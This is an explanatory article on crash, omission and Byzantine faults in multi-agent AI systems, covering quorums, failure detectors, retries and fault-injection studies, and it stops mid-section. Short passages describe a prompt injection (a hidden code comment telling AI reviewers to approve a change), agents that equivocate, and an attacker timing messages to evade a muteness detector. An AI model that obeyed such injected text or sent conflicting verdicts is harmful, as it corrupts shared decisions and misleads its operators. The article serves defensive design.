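# Benign and Byzantine failure in distributed AI systems

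## Crash, omission and Byzantine faults, and how AI agents exhibit them

A distributed AI system is a set of agents or machines that exchange messages and must keep working, and often agree with one another, when some of them fail. The agents may be programs built on large language models that write code, check each other's work and call outside tools. The machines may be processors that train a single model together. Engineers describe failures in these systems with terms from distributed computing, which classify a fault by how the failed component behaves toward the others, not by its internal cause. A component with a benign fault goes silent or sends messages late, but never sends false ones. A Byzantine fault allows a component to behave in any way, including sending false messages or contradictory messages to different recipients.

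Benign and Byzantine faults need different defences. A system can wait, ask again or switch to a spare when a component goes silent. These measures help little against a component that answers promptly but falsely, and the designs that do help require more machines and messages. AI agents complicate this division because a language model can return a fluent, well-formed answer that is wrong, even though no machine has broken down and nobody intends harm.

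### A proposer and three reviewers

Suppose a company lets AI agents maintain a live payment service. A proposer agent writes changes to the service, numbers them and sends each one to three reviewer agents, A, B and C. Each reviewer controls the servers of one region. It examines the change and sends its verdict to the other two reviewers. Once it has two matching verdicts out of the three (its own counts as one), it installs the change in its region if they approve it and discards the change if they reject it.

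The reviewers are replicas, which all do the same job so that the service survives if some of them fail. By convention, n is the number of replicas and f is the largest number of faulty replicas the design is meant to tolerate. The two matching verdicts form a quorum, the number of matching replies a protocol requires before it acts.

Reviewer C can fail in several benign ways. In a crash fault, it stops and sends nothing more. In an omission fault, it fails to send or receive some messages but otherwise behaves correctly. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, model a failure to receive as a processor that continues as though some of its messages had never arrived. Blanton (2026) warns in lecture slides on distributed systems that other components may be unable to tell either kind of omission from a message that the network lost. In a timing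 fault, C sends the right verdict too late.

In a Byzantine, or arbitrary, fault, C may approve a change that it never read, invent a test result or send nonsense. Equivocation is the Byzantine behaviour that most directly undermines agreement. A component equivocates when it sends conflicting messages about the same matter to different recipients, as when C tells A "approve" and B "reject". The proposer can also equivocate by sending one version of change 212 to A and another, under the same number, to B and C.

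### Agreement, and assumptions about time

The reviewers have to solve a consensus problem. Dwork and colleagues define the problem for a group of processors that each start with some value. All correct processors must decide on the same value, and if they all started with the same one, that value must be the decision. The second requirement prevents a protocol from simply rejecting every change regardless of the verdicts. It also means that if all three AI reviewers sincerely mistake a harmful change for a harmless one, a correctly working protocol will install it.

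Safety means that two correct reviewers never act on different verdicts and that no decision breaks the rule about unanimous starting values. Liveness means that the system eventually reaches a decision. Both are needed, because a system could satisfy safety by never deciding anything.

Liveness depends on timing, because reviewer A cannot tell whether C has crashed or is just slow unless it knows how slow a working C can be. A synchronous system has fixed, known limits on how long a message takes and on how far one processor can lag behind another, so silence past the limit proves a fault. An asynchronous system has no such limits. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof by Dolev and others, building on work by Fischer and others, that if either limit is missing, no deterministic consensus protocol can tolerate even a single crash.

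Dwork and colleagues assume partial synchrony rather than guessing a time limit and treating every late component as faulty. If the guess is too short, every working processor soon counts as faulty, and a consensus protocol guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty processors. Under partial synchrony, message delays are bounded, but only from some unknown moment on. (They also treat the case in which a bound holds throughout but its size is unknown.) After that moment, the bound has to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish. A protocol must therefore preserve safety however late the messages are, but must reach a decision only once the network has settled. Safety cannot depend on the network settling, because any violation happens at a definite time and the network could still settle afterwards. A protocol that is correct in every run in which the network eventually settles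 therefore never violates safety, even in runs in which the network never settles.

An agent that calls a hosted language model fits partial synchrony better than full synchrony or full asynchrony. It usually replies in seconds or minutes. An overloaded server can delay its replies without warning, but the overload eventually passes.

### Why a Byzantine design covers crashes and a crash design does not cover lies

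The fault classes are nested, with each milder class a special case of the more severe ones. A crash is an omission fault in which the component omits every message after some point, an omission is an infinite delay, and a Byzantine component may be silent or late. Dwork and colleagues rank their fault types in increasing order of destructiveness: crashes, omissions, Byzantine faults with unforgeable signatures, and Byzantine faults without them. They also use the nesting to conclude that a protocol they cite, which withstands Byzantine faults with signatures, withstands crashes and omissions as well. This follows because a guarantee that holds whatever f components do also holds when those components stop or omit messages.

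A design that tolerates f Byzantine faults also tolerates crashes and omissions, but they count toward the same limit. If it can tolerate only one faulty reviewer and one has already crashed, it cannot also tolerate one that gives false reviews. Under partial synchrony, Byzantine tolerance requires at least 3f + 1 replicas, compared with 2f + 1 for crashes and omissions.

A rule that is safe against crashes may not be safe against Byzantine faults, as the three reviewers show. Suppose A finds change 212 harmless, B finds it harmful, and C votes last. If C crashes after sending "approve" to A but before sending anything to B, A has two approvals and installs the change. B has one verdict each way, so it waits and can ask A how C voted. The system is slow but consistent. If C instead sends "approve" to A and "reject" to B, each has the two matching verdicts required to act, so A installs the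 change and B discards it. The rule was safe against crashes only because a reviewer that crashes does not send conflicting verdicts.

A component with a benign fault can become Byzantine when it restarts. Blanton lists processes with "amnesia", which restart in their initial state, and notes that they are often harder to handle than processes that stop for good. For example, C may approve change 212, crash, and restart with no record of its vote. If it then reviews the change again and rejects it, the others receive two conflicting votes. An agent built on a language model can fail this way because it may answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and after a restart it has no memory of the first attempt unless the designers have stored it elsewhere.

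### The Byzantine generals

The term "Byzantine fault" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Divisions of an army surround a city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The second condition is hard to state precisely because it requires defining a bad plan, which the paper does not attempt.

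They reduced the matter to a single commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, and set two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

To solve the original problem, each general takes a turn as commander and sends his own observation as the order. In the payment service, the proposer is the commander, its change is the order, and the reviewers are the lieutenants. The first condition must hold even when the proposer sends different changes to different reviewers. With ordinary messages, whose content the sender fully controls, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

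The result was not new in 1982. Lamport has written that the paper was mainly meant to name a problem he and his two coauthors had already introduced. He thought that the dining philosophers, a puzzle about programs competing for shared resources, had received more attention than it deserved because it was presented as a story, and he wanted a story for this problem too. He first made the generals Albanian because Albania was then so closed that he expected no Albanian reader to object. He changed them to Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians also lived in other countries.

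The practical concern behind the story was redundant hardware. In a missile defence system, for instance, several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. The vote is useful only if all the working processors start from the same input, and a faulty radar may send them different inputs. The solution by Lamport and colleagues makes the processors use the same value, but they noted that if the radar sends a meaningless value to everyone, the processors will all use it. Guarding against a bad reading requires more radars. Lamport and colleagues also wrote that people usually save money by assuming that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly, and that this assumption cannot be made when a system needs extremely high reliability.

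### Fault class and motive

A Byzantine fault need not be malicious, despite the term "traitor". If a flipped bit in reviewer C's memory turns a stored "reject" into an "approve", C has committed a Byzantine fault. Equivocation can also be accidental. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty input unit that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, so that some processors read a 0 and others a 1. Even a working clock may give two processors different times if they read it while it advances. Similarly, two reviewers can see different settings if they open the same configuration file a minute apart and it is edited in between.

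Conversely, a saboteur may commit only a benign fault. Someone who has taken control of C and wants to delay a security fix can make C send no messages. This is an omission fault, so a design that tolerates omissions can handle it, up to its limit f. In the 1982 algorithms, the lieutenants retreat by default if a traitorous commander sends no order.

Motive affects how likely a fault is, and therefore how strong a defence must be. In a simple signature scheme described by Lamport and colleagues, a processor treats a message as a number M, multiplies it by a secret odd number K, and takes the remainder on division by P, a large power of two. A processor that malfunctions at random and does not hold K will produce the right signature with probability 1/P. A malicious operator can calculate K from one odd M and its signature, and can then sign any message. Both kinds of forgery are Byzantine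 faults, but under this scheme only the random kind is rare enough to ignore, so Lamport and colleagues refer readers to cryptography for protection against a "malicious intelligence".

### Agent failures by class

Many catalogues of agent failure group failures by cause. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises one by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 failure modes in more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven agent frameworks and grouped them under system design, misalignment between agents, and failed verification. Such a list helps a developer decide what to repair, but it does not determine the fault class, because one cause can lead to several classes of fault. For example, poor error handling may leave a reviewer silent or let it pass on a garbled result as a sound one.

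Mittal (2026) comes closer to the classical scheme in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* by asking what an agent gets back when it delegates work to another. He considers an open network where agents advertise their skills and call one another through shared protocols, and the caller cannot inspect the agent it calls. The paper is conceptual, with no measurements of a live system. He lists seven failures: crash, timeout or omission, refusal, a partial or degraded result, a confident wrong answer, drift, and misrouting. Drift means that an agent's reliability changes, typically because its provider has replaced the underlying model, while its advertisement stays the same. Misrouting means that a task reaches an agent whose advertised skill does not match what the task requires.

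Prompt injection and equivocation belong beside these faults. In a prompt injection, an agent carries out instructions contained in text it should treat only as material to work on. For example, a comment hidden in the code of change 212 might contain an instruction for any AI reviewer to approve the change. Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported injections that cascade from one agent to the next, agents that misread each other's messages, and tasks that wait for each other in a circle. Circular waiting is purely a liveness failure and may occur even when no agent is faulty. Mittal's list has no separate category for agents that equivocate.

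| Failure | In the payment service | Fault class | Can the caller observe it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | C stops for good | Crash (benign) | Yes, as silence past a deadline |
| Timeout or omission | C's verdict comes late or never | Timing or omission (benign) | Yes, as lateness or silence |
| Refusal | C declines to review | None if the protocol allows it; a missing vote for the quorum | Yes, if C reports it |
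| Partial result | C checks half of the change | Close to omission if C reports the gap; Byzantine if the verdict passes for a full one | Only if C reports it |
| Confident wrong answer | C sincerely approves a harmful change | Disputed | No |
| Drift | C errs more often after a model update | No single fault; a change in how often the others occur | No |
| Misrouting | C receives a change outside its competence | A fault in assigning the work; leads to refusal or a wrong answer | Only if C declines |
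| Prompt injection | C obeys a comment in the code | Byzantine, though C may merely fall silent | Not from the verdict alone |
| Equivocation | C tells A "approve" and B "reject" | Byzantine | Not by one recipient; A and B must compare messages |

Mittal himself links the confident wrong answer to the Byzantine class. The entries for refusal, partial results, drift and misrouting follow from the definitions and are open to some debate. Refusal, which he calls honest and useful, is the clearest example of how an agent can leave a task undone without a fault.

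### What a caller can observe

According to Mittal, crashes, timeouts and omissions are directly observable, and refusals and partial results are observable if the agent's builders have made it report them. A confident wrong answer gives no sign that it is wrong, so the caller can detect it only by setting a test with a known answer, asking a judge, or checking the result against a condition it must satisfy.

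An experiment by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, puts numbers on part of this. They ran teams of language-model agents on 100 tasks, among them web navigation and software repair, and deliberately damaged messages between the agents. They then looked at 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records and asked in how many the work had simply continued, with no immediate sign of trouble. Overall it was 20.7%, but the kind of damage made an enormous difference:

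| Damage to the message | Share of failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Handover of evidence lost | 0% |
| Deadline missed | 0% |

In one run, a worker agent's message reached the verifier in valid form but without three required evidence fields, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence. This strict standard of success probably accounts for part of the 76.2% figure. Zhou and colleagues also damaged messages in transit rather than altering the agents, but this makes little difference to the recipient, because a truncated message that still parses looks the same whether the sender or the channel cut it short.

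*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, includes a separate "silent" dimension for a similar reason. A request can succeed at the infrastructure level but still fail at the application level.

A caller that observes silence can infer that something is wrong, but very little about what. When Zhou and colleagues disturbed the lower layers of the network, lost packets, irregular delays, temporary partitions and reset connections all caused timeouts. The same fixed delay produced a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. If reviewer A receives no verdict from C, it cannot tell whether C has crashed, is slow, never received the change or is deliberately withholding its verdict.

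### The disputed entry

Specialists disagree on how to classify a confident wrong answer. Mittal describes an agent that summarises a contract's indemnification clauses in clean legal prose but misstates which party indemnifies which. He writes that this is formally a Byzantine fault, because that class includes any incorrect output, but that the standard Byzantine defences fit it badly. The agent is not an adversary, since it faithfully reports a mistaken belief. Agents that share training data and prompts also tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so a large majority can be wrong together. Engineers would call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several replicas fail at once.

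*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also counts such agents as Byzantine, but divides Byzantine agents into two groups. "Faulty" agents follow the protocol but answer wrongly through error or limited ability, while "adversarial" agents depart from it, for example by sending inconsistent information to different neighbours. In the main seven-agent tests, two agents are faulty because they run a weaker model. Reliable agents cannot tell the two groups apart, and a faulty agent may stop counting as faulty if further rounds of discussion correct its answer.

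Under a narrower usage, a confident wrong answer would not count as a Byzantine failure. Blanton lists incorrect replies separately and reserves the term for a process that fails differently towards different observers. By that definition, a reviewer that sincerely approves a harmful change and tells everyone the same has only given an incorrect response. The definitions alone do not determine whether it should count towards the fault allowance f.

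## Timeouts, retries and checkpoints, and the faults they miss

A system can often recover when a component stops responding, even without identifying the cause. It waits for a set time, assumes the component has failed, and reruns the work. Platforms that run AI agents rely heavily on this procedure, but it starts only when a component stops responding or returns an error message.

### From silence to recovery

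Suppose reviewer C in the payment service stops halfway through its review of change 212. A typical recovery goes as follows:

1. While C is running, it sends a heartbeat every five seconds, a short message that shows only that it is still there.
2. A monitoring program restarts a timer at each heartbeat. If thirty seconds pass without one, the timeout expires.
3. The monitor marks C as suspected. It withdraws the suspicion if another heartbeat arrives.
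4. If none does, the monitor starts a new copy of C, which loads the last checkpoint, a saved record of the work completed so far.
5. The new copy retries the step that C left unfinished.
6. If that step has outside effects, the system that carries it out first checks whether it has already done so.

The last check is necessary because C may have crashed after acting but before recording the action. Installing the same change twice may be harmless, but paying a customer's refund twice is not. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier attached to the request. The payment system stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. With an AI agent, the surrounding program should create the key, for instance from the run and step numbers. A key computed from the model's text could change between attempts,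 because the model may word the same request differently.

Abnormal, a company whose AI agents perform tens of thousands of security tasks a day, has described why it adopted this kind of recovery. One of its agents investigates emails and decides whether they are threats. It originally ran on Kafka, a system that queues messages for other programs to process, with one message for each complete run of the agent. If any step failed, the message went to a retry queue and the agent started over. This was acceptable while runs were short, but as the agent made more calls to models and internal services, each restart repeated more expensive work. In a hypothetical run of 50 steps where each step fails 5% of the time, an agent that starts over after every failure needs about 240 steps on average to finish, while one that repeats only the failed step needs about 53.

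Abnormal now uses Temporal, a platform that records a program's progress so that the program can continue after a crash. Temporal separates a workflow, which decides what happens next, from activities, which do the outside work. The workflow code must make the same decisions whenever it runs on the same recorded history. A language model's output can vary between runs, so model calls are activities, as are tool calls. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code from the start, but supplies the recorded result of every completed activity instead of repeating it. It then resumes work at the first incomplete activity.

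Each activity can have its own timeout and retry rules. At Abnormal, a temporary fault at a model provider may justify an immediate retry, a service that limits request rates may need a longer pause, and an action that changes outside data may need an idempotency key. If an unavailable service holds evidence essential to the investigation, the agent may have to withhold its verdict, but it can continue without less important evidence.

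Recorded results also prevent the "amnesia" that can turn a crash into conflicting votes. When C restarts, it reads its earlier verdict from the record instead of asking the model again. But wrong verdicts are recorded too. If the model mistakenly approved change 212, that activity counts as complete, and every replay returns the same approval.

### Why a timeout cannot tell slow from dead

The monitor can only suspect that C has crashed, because a slow reviewer can be just as silent. Suppose C has crashed in one run, while in another it is working and its verdict will arrive in an hour. Until then, the other reviewers receive the same messages in both runs. If the protocol lets them proceed without C after thirty seconds, it excludes a working reviewer in the second run, but if it makes them wait for C, they wait forever in the first.

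No protocol can remove this difficulty altogether. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that in an asynchronous system every protocol for agreeing on a single yes or no may fail to terminate, even if only one process can be faulty. Their proof starts from a state in which both outcomes are still possible, then shows that the network can deliver messages in an order that keeps both possible indefinitely, without losing any message.

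Fischer and colleagues contrast this result with synchronous systems, for which solutions to the Byzantine Generals problem already existed. The theorem does not imply that endless runs are likely. They require the delays to fall in exactly the wrong order again and again, and in practice most protocols finish.

The more common problem is choosing the timeout. *Introducing Meerkat*, by Larisch, Halley and Leite, describes this problem at Cloudflare, whose network spans more than 330 data centres. Many of Cloudflare's systems use Raft, a crash-tolerant consensus protocol in which one replica, the leader, handles all writes. If the timeout is shorter than the network delay, the other replicas keep holding elections to replace a working leader, and each election blocks writes. If the timeout is too long, writes stay blocked while the replicas wait for a leader that has crashed. Delays between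 Cloudflare's data centres vary so much that its engineers found the timeouts especially hard to tune.

### Failure detectors that may be wrong

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, accepted that some suspicions will be false and worked out how many a protocol can tolerate. They characterised failure detectors by two properties: completeness, which requires the detector to suspect components that have crashed, and accuracy, which restricts its suspicions of components that have not crashed. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting every component or accurate by suspecting none.

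If a majority of components work correctly, consensus requires little accuracy from the failure detector. It is enough that, after some unknown moment, there is one working component that no other working component suspects. The detector may keep wrongly suspecting all the others from time to time. Chandra and Toueg showed that consensus is therefore possible even with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes.

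A protocol can use such a detector by letting the components take turns as coordinator. The coordinator proposes a value, and the others either receive it or suspect the coordinator and move on to the next one. A false suspicion wastes a round but cannot cause conflicting decisions, because each decision needs a majority, any two majorities share at least one member, and a new coordinator must ask a majority about earlier proposals before making its own. Once the turn reaches the component that nobody suspects, the protocol can finish.

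This does not contradict the 1985 result, because no program can provide such a detector in a fully asynchronous system. Under partial synchrony, a program can provide one by lengthening its timeout for a component whenever a suspicion of that component proves false. After enough mistakes, the timeout exceeds the actual delay and the false suspicions stop.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2020

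Sometimes a node loses contact with a working machine that other nodes can still reach. On 2 November 2020, this started an outage that disrupted Cloudflare's dashboard and API, the interface for customers' programs, for six hours and 33 minutes. At the worst moments only 75% of API requests succeeded, and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than usual. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, gives the company's account.

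At 14:43 UTC, a network switch partially failed. It still ran some of its control protocols but no longer forwarded all the data it received. A complete failure would have been easier to handle because traffic would have moved to the switch's partner. The faulty switch served one machine in a three-node cluster running etcd, a Raft-based store that other systems use to coordinate. Node 1 lost contact with node 3, the leader, but both could still communicate with node 2.

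Node 1 therefore called an election and voted for itself, while node 2 voted for node 3, which it could still reach. No election produced a leader that node 1 could reach, so node 1 kept calling elections, each of which blocked all writes. Making node 2 the leader would have solved the problem, because it had working connections to both other nodes, but the elections did not settle on it. The cluster remained read-only until the switch recovered by itself, six minutes after failing.

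By then, automatic recovery had caused a larger problem. Two database clusters used etcd to report that their main databases were healthy. When they could no longer do so, the management system promoted a replica in each cluster. No data was lost, but a defect in the management system forced it to rebuild all the other replicas after a promotion. One of the two clusters handled logins and API authentication, and its new main database could not carry the load without a replica. The rebuild took until 21:20. Cloudflare had worked to make promotion start within a minute. After the outage, its engineers changed the settings because, for at least one database, responding that quickly could do more harm than the fault.

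Lianza and Snook originally called the switch failure a Byzantine fault because the nodes had conflicting views of the cluster. In a postscript, they conceded that "omission fault" was the better term, as other specialists had pointed out, and that systems can tolerate such faults without Byzantine protocols. The correction is sound because no node sent a false message. Node 1 had in fact lost contact with the leader, while node 2 could still reach it. Raft was still not built to handle this fault. As Lianza and Snook explain, it treats a member as either available or unavailable, and node 3 was available to only one of its two neighbours.

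The system lost liveness but remained safe. Other systems have fared worse when parts of a network lose contact. Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, studied 136 such failures in 25 widely used systems and found that most had catastrophic effects, such as data loss. Cloudflare has since been developing Meerkat, an experimental service in which any replica can handle writes and no timeout halts progress. Larisch and colleagues say that one failed machine or degraded link should not make Meerkat unavailable, but that it too does not handle Byzantine faults.

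### Components that send heartbeats but do no work

A heartbeat shows only that some part of a component is running. Reviewer C's program might send heartbeats on time while its call to the language model hangs, or C might keep posting progress notes and never deliver a verdict. Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) named this kind of fault muteness in *Muteness Failure Detectors*. A mute process stops sending the messages its algorithm requires but may still send others, such as "I am alive".

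A crashed process is always mute, but a process can also be mute without having crashed, and muteness is only one of many Byzantine behaviours. *Tolerating Arbitrary Failures With State Machine Replication* (Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui, 2005) defines a process as mute towards a recipient if, after some time, that recipient receives no more of the algorithm's messages from it. C may therefore be mute towards A while it still sends verdicts to B.

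A crash detector doesn't need to know what the components it monitors are doing, because a crash looks the same whatever the program, but a detector for Byzantine faults does. Doudou and colleagues imagine a process that correctly runs one agreement algorithm while all the others correctly run another. To the others, it is Byzantine, even though it follows its own instructions. They also consider a perfect crash detector, which never misses a crash or raises a false alarm. A process that sends heartbeats but no algorithm messages has not crashed, so the detector never suspects it, and the others can wait for it forever.

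Their muteness detector therefore uses the algorithm's own messages instead of heartbeats. At the start of each round, the algorithm gives the detector a list of the processes that must send everyone a message. When one of them sends a message in the correct format, the algorithm reports that the process is not mute. If no such message arrives before the timeout, the detector suspects the process, but it withdraws the suspicion if one arrives later. The timeout grows each round, for instance by doubling, because it has to cover both the network delay and the time the algorithm takes between messages.

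This works only if the protocol requires every correct process to communicate regularly. If C could finish and then send no more messages, completeness would require the detector to suspect C, while accuracy could require the detector to stop suspecting it. In the payment service, the detector would need to know that C must send a verdict on change 212 to both A and B, and what counts as a verdict. Progress notes from C would not reset the detector's timer.

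A false verdict in the correct format would reset the muteness detector's timer. The detector does not catch invalid or conflicting messages, which Doudou and colleagues leave to the agreement protocol. That protocol uses signatures and requires that fewer than one-third of the processes be Byzantine. An attacker who always sends a message just before the timeout also escapes suspicion.

A system should not automatically expel a process it suspects, either. Doudou and colleagues criticise two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, for excluding suspected processes even if they are only slow. If two of seven replicas are Byzantine, the faulty share is below one-third. Expelling one slow but honest replica raises that share to two of six, which is exactly one-third and too high for the safety guarantee.

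### What a retry does to wrong answers

Retries do little about wrong replies. Suppose each request to an agent has a 10% chance of getting no reply, a 5% chance of a wrong reply and an 85% chance of a right one. The caller makes up to three attempts and accepts the first reply. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all three go unanswered is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

A wrong reply never triggers a retry, because the caller stops once it receives any reply. The first attempt returns a wrong reply 5% of the time. The second happens only if the first goes unanswered, which is 10% of the time, so it adds 0.5%, and the third adds 0.05%. Retrying therefore raises wrong replies from 5% to about 5.6% of requests. More requests get answered, but the share of replies that are wrong stays at one in eighteen.

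| Outcome | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Up to three attempts and a check that catches 80% of wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply accepted | 10% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Wrong reply accepted | 5% | 5.55% | 1.16% |
| Right reply accepted | 85% | 94.35% | 98.57% |

The last column adds a check that catches four out of five wrong replies and never rejects a right one. The check turns most wrong replies into visible failures, which a retry can fix. Both columns for three attempts assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. An outage at the model provider can leave all three without a reply, and a model that misreads a request once may misread it the same way again.

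### Injecting faults into agent systems

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested which faults real agent systems correct and which they pass on. They defined 15 faults, none of them a crash or a timeout, and introduced them by editing the agents' instructions, rewriting their output before it reached its recipient, or rerouting messages. They tested three systems:

- MetaGPT is a team of agents that write software in a fixed sequence. It worked on 164 programming tasks.
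- Table-Critic answers questions about tables. A judge agent examines each answer and sends it back for correction if it finds an error. It received 400 questions.
- Camel pairs two agents that work through a task in conversation, in this case 251 tasks in a simulated online shop.

Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3. Both models now have newer successors. The main measure was the share of tasks a system still solved with a fault, out of those it had solved without one.

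| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call, or wrong values in it | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |
| Plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Two conflicting roles given to one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague request from the user | At most 13.7% | 17–41% |
| Order to trust another agent without checking | 0% | 6–71% |

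Ordinary software can detect the faults in the first two rows. When a malformed tool call produces an error, the system tries again. MetaGPT's program uses fixed rules to filter out duplicated messages before any agent reads them. Recovery from tool calls with wrong values is more surprising, because the calls were correctly formatted. Jia and colleagues credit feedback from the tools, so a fault in meaning can also be repaired if something outside the agent reacts to it. Camel, which has no comparable way to catch errors, did worse on tool faults.

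When the injected fault was an invented fact in otherwise well-formed text, MetaGPT solved only 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. It did much better when information was lost, solving over 90%, compared with about 67% for Camel. All MetaGPT agents can read a shared pool of messages and look up what is missing. Zhou and colleagues had found that missing content was the damage most likely to go unnoticed, and a shared record is a fairly simple remedy for it.

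Jia and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the systems to their structure, especially Table-Critic's cycle of judging and correcting. This is plausible, but the systems worked on different tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of structure from that of the task. The low scores for altered requests also need careful interpretation, because one edit replaced "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately", and no agent can recover the original request from that without asking the user.

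The last row of the table shows how a check can fail. Jia and colleagues instructed the judge in Table-Critic to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.61% of the tasks, because the judge often ignored the instruction and challenged the suspicious reasoning. GPT-5 was the stronger model on the undisturbed tasks, but with it the system solved only 6.32%. The GPT-5 judge followed the instruction and accepted the errors, so the correction step never began.

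## How many agents each kind of fault requires

In Table-Critic, a single judge was the only check on errors before the final answer. Designers can instead require several agents to agree before the system acts, as the payment service does with its three reviewers. The number of agents needed depends on what a faulty one can do. Under partial synchrony, a system needs at least 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f crashes and 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults. Both minimums follow from how much any two quorums overlap.

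### Quorums and crashes

A protocol must be able to act when f of its n replicas don't reply, so it can wait for at most n − f replies. If it waited for more, f crashed replicas could block it forever.

The quorum must also be large enough that two groups cannot make opposite decisions without knowing about each other. Two groups of n − f replicas have 2(n − f) members in total, counting shared members twice. Since there are only n replicas, at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f of them belong to both groups.

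If replicas can only crash, two quorums need to share only one member, because that member took part in the earlier decision, is still responding, and reports the decision truthfully. The condition n − 2f ≥ 1 gives n ≥ 2f + 1. With exactly 2f + 1 replicas, the quorum is f + 1, a simple majority.

In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Liskov (2010) reaches the same number by following a single request. The system must be able to carry out the request without f replicas, since they may have crashed. But those f may only be slow, in which case up to f of the replicas that processed the request can still crash afterwards. At least f + 1 must therefore process it, so that one survives with a record of it. Adding the f that did not answer gives 2f + 1.

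Paxos, which Lamport submitted for publication in 1989, uses majorities in this way, as do Raft and Liskov's Viewstamped Replication. All three tolerate crashes but not Byzantine faults. Suppose the payment service ran Paxos, and A and C had accepted "install change 212". They are a majority of the three agents, so that is now the decision. The proposer then crashes before B hears of it. A new proposer must first ask a majority what they have already accepted, and if they report any values, it must propose the most recent one again. If B and C answer, C reports "install", and the decision stands. It would also stand with any other majority, because every majority includes A or C.

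The guarantee now depends entirely on C's report. If C claims to have accepted nothing, the new proposer can propose "discard". B and C then accept that, and the service has made two opposite decisions about one change.

### Three reviewers and one equivocator

In the original example, each reviewer acts once it has two matching verdicts, counting its own. This voting rule can fail in the same way, without a crash or a change of proposer, when C is Byzantine and A and B honestly disagree about the change.

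1. The proposer sends change 212 to A, B and C.
2. A finds it harmless and sends "approve" to B and C.
3. B finds it harmful and sends "reject" to A and C.
4. C sends "approve" to A.
5. C sends "reject" to B.

| | A's verdict | B's verdict | C's verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What A has received | approve | reject | approve | installs the change |
| What B has received | approve | reject | reject | discards the change |

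No message was lost or late, and A and B both followed the rule. Their quorums, A with C and B with C, share only C, which lied.

A and B might try to catch C by comparing what it told them. With unsigned messages this fails, because B hears from A that C approved and from C that it rejected, and cannot tell which of them is lying. Lamport and colleagues used this kind of ambiguity to argue that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. They then extended the result to larger armies. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of that army and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. (They also advised readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, since they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and pointed to a rigorous proof elsewhere.)

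Raising the quorum to three would stop C from splitting the other two, since A would need B's approval as well. But then any reviewer could block every change by staying silent.

### Four reviewers and a quorum of three

When up to f of n replicas may be Byzantine, any two quorums must share more than f replicas, so that at least one shared replica is non-faulty. The overlap is at least n − 2f, so the condition is n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. The smallest possible n is therefore 3f + 1. Each quorum then has 2f + 1 replicas, and any two share at least f + 1.

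For one faulty reviewer, this means four reviewers and a quorum of three. The fourth reviewer, D, is honest. A installs the change only if it has three approvals. C can supply one of them, so at least two honest reviewers must have approved. B discards the change only if it has three rejections, so at least two honest reviewers must have rejected it. An honest reviewer gives everyone the same verdict, so A could install the change and B discard it only if there were at least four honest reviewers, and there are three.

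Suppose D approves, and C again tells A that it approves and B that it rejects. A has approvals from itself, C and D, so it installs the change. B has two approvals and two rejections, so it waits. If the reviewers sign their verdicts, A can forward the three signed approvals to B, which can safely follow them because nobody can assemble three signed rejections.

A single vote may still produce no decision. If C rejects the change to everyone, all the reviewers see a two-two split and nobody acts. Practical protocols therefore have replicas confirm one leader's proposal rather than pool their opinions, and replace the leader if its proposal does not get a quorum.

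Adding reviewers does not help unless the quorum also grows. Suppose there are five reviewers and a simple majority of three decides. If A and D approve while B and E reject, C can tell the first pair that it approves and the second pair that it rejects, so each pair counts three votes for its own decision.

| Faults tolerated (f) | Replicas and quorum, crashes only | Replicas and quorum, Byzantine faults | Minimum overlap of two Byzantine quorums |
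|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, quorum 2 | 4, quorum 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5, quorum 3 | 7, quorum 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7, quorum 4 | 10, quorum 7 | 4 |

### Why a better protocol cannot manage with fewer

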